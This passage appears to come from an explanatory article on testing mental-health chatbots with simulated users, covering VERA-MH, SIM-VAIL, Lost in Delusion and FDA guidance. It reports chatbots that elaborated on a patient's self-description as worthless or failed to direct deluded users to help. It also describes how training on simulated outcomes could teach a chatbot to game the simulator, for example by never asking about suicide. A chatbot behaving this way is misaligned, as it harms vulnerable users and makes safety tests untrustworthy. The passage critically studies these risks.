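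These are good results, but the scorers missed some serious faults. Clinicians rated the potential for harm as high 106 times, and the four language models tested as scorers each caught between 82 and 90 of those cases. The GPT-4o scorer also agreed with clinicians much more closely on conversations with GPT-4o (0.92) than on those with Gemini 3 (0.71). If a scorer is less accurate for one chatbot than for another, it can distort their ranking even when the simulated users are perfect.

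Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at 2.9 out of 5 on average. They agreed with the intended level of suicide risk in 72 per cent of ratings, and when they disagreed they usually judged the risk to be lower. Results for "high-risk users" may therefore include some users who didn't seem to be at high risk.

Weilnhammer and colleagues' framework, SIM-VAIL, covers a wider range of problems. It combines five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or approval for a risky plan. A simulated user for each of the 30 combinations talked three times with each of nine chatbots, all from 2025 or earlier, which gave 810 conversations. Concerning chatbot behaviour was most common with users vulnerable to psychosis or mania, and usually increased as a conversation went on.

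The language model playing the user had instructions to draw out a safety failure, and it stopped once it judged that one had occurred. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" and say they are not predictions about individuals. The word "floor" fits the kinds of failure they found, because a wider range of users would probably reveal more kinds, but it doesn't fit the frequency of failure, which could be lower among people who are not trying to provoke one.

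The scorer's ratings of concerning behaviour correlated at 0.49 with those of individual clinicians, whose ratings correlated at only 0.41 with each other. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the scorer is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. Matching a clinician is a low standard here, since one clinician's ratings explain only about 17 per cent of the variation in another's.

Their ranking also needs checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02 out of 10, but Claude models also played the users and scored the replies. The researchers therefore retested it with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. They point out that this is still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02, but that score came from the original test. To rule out bias towards Claude models, they would have to retest the other chatbots with GPT-5 too.

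### Fixing the user's distress in advance

The simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* follow a 16-message schedule that goes from no distress to mild distress, then to moderate distress, and finally to moderate distress with thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. One schedule gives each phase four messages, and two others extend the mild or the moderate phase. Each character goes through the same schedule with and without a delusional belief. The simulated users had 4,200 conversations with six chatbots in total.

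The schedule is fixed, so a chatbot can't look better just because its users became less distressed. The matched conversations also isolate the effect of the delusion. The small open model OLMo-3-7B directed users to help during the last phase in 66 per cent of conversations without a delusion and 22 per cent of those with one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did not have this problem. When asked, even the weaker models usually recognised that deluded users were distressed, but they often failed to act on it.

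The fixed schedule also prevents a chatbot's replies from calming the user or making things worse. The study therefore can't show whether the replies harm anyone, and *Lost in Delusion* states that it measures responses, not clinical outcomes.

Even with a schedule, the conversations can still differ because the user reacts to each reply. *Lost in Delusion* suggests replaying saved conversations so that every system answers the same messages. Weilnhammer and colleagues used a similar method to study how a conversation develops. They replaced a concerning reply with a safer one, continued both versions, and found that the chatbot's later replies were less concerning after the safer one. This supports a mechanism claim about the chatbot's behaviour, but not about the user's mind.

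| Design | What determines whether there was harm | Main advantage | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol trial | A language model selects events in the following week | Can represent harm after a session | Findings that don't depend on the outcome rule |
| VERA-MH | Questions about the chatbot's replies | Trained clinicians apply them consistently | Effects on the user, and harms unrelated to suicide risk |
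| SIM-VAIL | Ratings of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 | Finds failures with many kinds of user | Realistic failure rates |
| *Lost in Delusion* | Ratings of the chatbot's replies | Every chatbot faces the same level of distress | Any effect of the chatbot on that distress |

### A rubric also contains a theory of harm

A *rubric* is a set of scoring criteria like those in VERA-MH. Its designers have to make causal assumptions about which replies harm people. For instance, SIM-VAIL gives a chatbot a worse score for repeatedly telling a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder that they are completely safe. The designers assume that such reassurance maintains the disorder, and if they are wrong, the rubric penalises kind replies.

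Much of VERA-MH's result on whether the chatbot asked about risk depends on the assumption that failing to ask is harmful. In 53 per cent of ratings in this area, clinicians gave the worst rating because the chatbot hadn't established whether the user was suicidal or currently safe. The designers had good reasons to include this criterion, since they consulted research, clinical guidelines and people who had been suicidal. But the clinicians' agreement shows only that they can recognise the omission, not how often it harms someone. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and had trained together on the rubric.

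A rubric still has two advantages over an outcome rule hidden in a language model. Anyone can read its criteria and object to one of them, and the scores don't change what the simulated user does next. An evaluator can also easily test a disputed criterion by removing it and rescoring the same transcripts. In VERA-MH, the evaluator would first have to change the program to go through every question, because it normally moves on to the next area after the first fault.

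### Training a chatbot on simulated outcomes

Steenstra and colleagues propose using the simulated outcomes to train safer chatbots. The developer would reward a chatbot when a simulated patient becomes less hopeless or doesn't die by suicide, and penalise it when the patient is harmed. Over many conversations, the chatbot would learn which replies earn the most reward.

The chatbot would learn what works in the simulator, whether or not it works on people. In the group's earlier simulator, a patient's scores fell after they answered friendly questions about drinking. A chatbot trained on those scores might learn to avoid the subject. If a language model simulates the week after each conversation and produces more suicides whenever the conversation mentioned suicide, a chatbot could earn more reward by never asking about it. VERA-MH would give that chatbot the worst rating for failing to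 ask.

The simulator's errors also matter more in training than in evaluation, because training selects the highest-scoring replies, and a reply can score highly either by being good or by benefiting from an error. If true benefits and errors are unrelated, both follow a bell curve, and have the same standard deviation, then on average half the apparent advantage of the top-scoring replies is error. If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of the benefits, error accounts for four fifths of the advantage.

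Some real benefit remains in both cases, so the proposal isn't hopeless. But the developer can't use the training simulator to show that the chatbot has improved, because the chatbot will score well there even if it has only learned the simulator's quirks. A better test would use a simulator with a different causal theory and language model, a clinical rubric that played no part in training, and eventually a trial with people. Steenstra and colleagues warn that developers could train models to pass safety tests without removing their capacity for harm.

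### What regulators and modellers ask for

Steenstra and colleagues hope that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will use simulations to decide which mental health chatbots to exclude. Limiting simulations to this use is sensible because a regulator can reject a chatbot for one dangerous reply but needs much stronger evidence to approve it. The researchers describe their framework as useful before trials with people but "not as sufficient proof of safety".

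In its 2023 guidance on computer models in applications for medical devices, the FDA asks a company to state the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it, called the *context of use*. The company then considers how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be. The greater this combined risk, the stronger the evidence for the model has to be.

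If a clinic uses the alcohol trial to choose transcripts for its psychologists to read, an unrealistic simulated patient mostly wastes the psychologists' time. If the clinic uses the trial as its only evidence that a counsellor is safe, the same flaw could lead to a death. The guidance doesn't formally apply to patients played by a language model, because it covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes purely data-driven ones, but its principle of matching the evidence to the decision is still a good one.

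In 2006, Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced a reporting standard for agent-based models called ODD, for "Overview, Design concepts, Details". Authors who follow it describe the model's purpose, its state variables, the order of events, the starting values and every rule, in enough detail for someone else to rebuild the model. For a simulated-user evaluation, the description should include the exact prompts and the language model's version and settings. A complete description of the alcohol trial would show whether the prompt for adverse events mentions the link from hopelessness to suicide.

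*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) recommends that modellers also compare results with independent data and existing models, involve subject experts, and record why they chose each validation method. Evaluators should also save full transcripts, since companies can change their models without notice, as Belli and colleagues warn, and without transcripts nobody could check even what the AI said.

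### Rewriting an overstated conclusion

Steenstra and colleagues write that Character.AI's counsellor became an active participant in a patient's psychotic reality, "directly contributing to the patient's suicide". This combines claims about what the chatbot said and what its words caused.

The claim about what the chatbot said is mostly right but needs qualifying. The patient compared themselves to a broken tool that belongs in the trash, and the chatbot called this a good analogy and developed it. But it also said the patient had learned to think that way from their father. Steenstra and colleagues interpret the exchange as the chatbot confirming that the patient is worthless, but another reader might see a clumsy attempt to blame the father.

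The claim about what the words caused has no support beyond the order of events. A supported version of the conclusion would be:

In one session, Character.AI's "Psychologist" elaborated on a simulated patient's description of themselves as a broken tool. The chatbot attributed the idea to the patient's father but, in the published exchange, never clearly disputed it. It could respond similarly to a person who sent similar messages, though the trial does not show how often. The simulated patient died by suicide the following week. Four of the thirty patients given a booklet also died, so this death alone is not evidence that the conversation contributed to it.

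Rerunning the week would strengthen the last part. If the patient died by suicide in 60 of 400 reruns after this session and in 32 of 400 after a chapter of the booklet, the researchers could add that, within this simulator, the session raised the risk of suicide that week from 8 to 15 per cent. They would have to keep that qualification until they had evidence from real people for the causal links that produced the difference.
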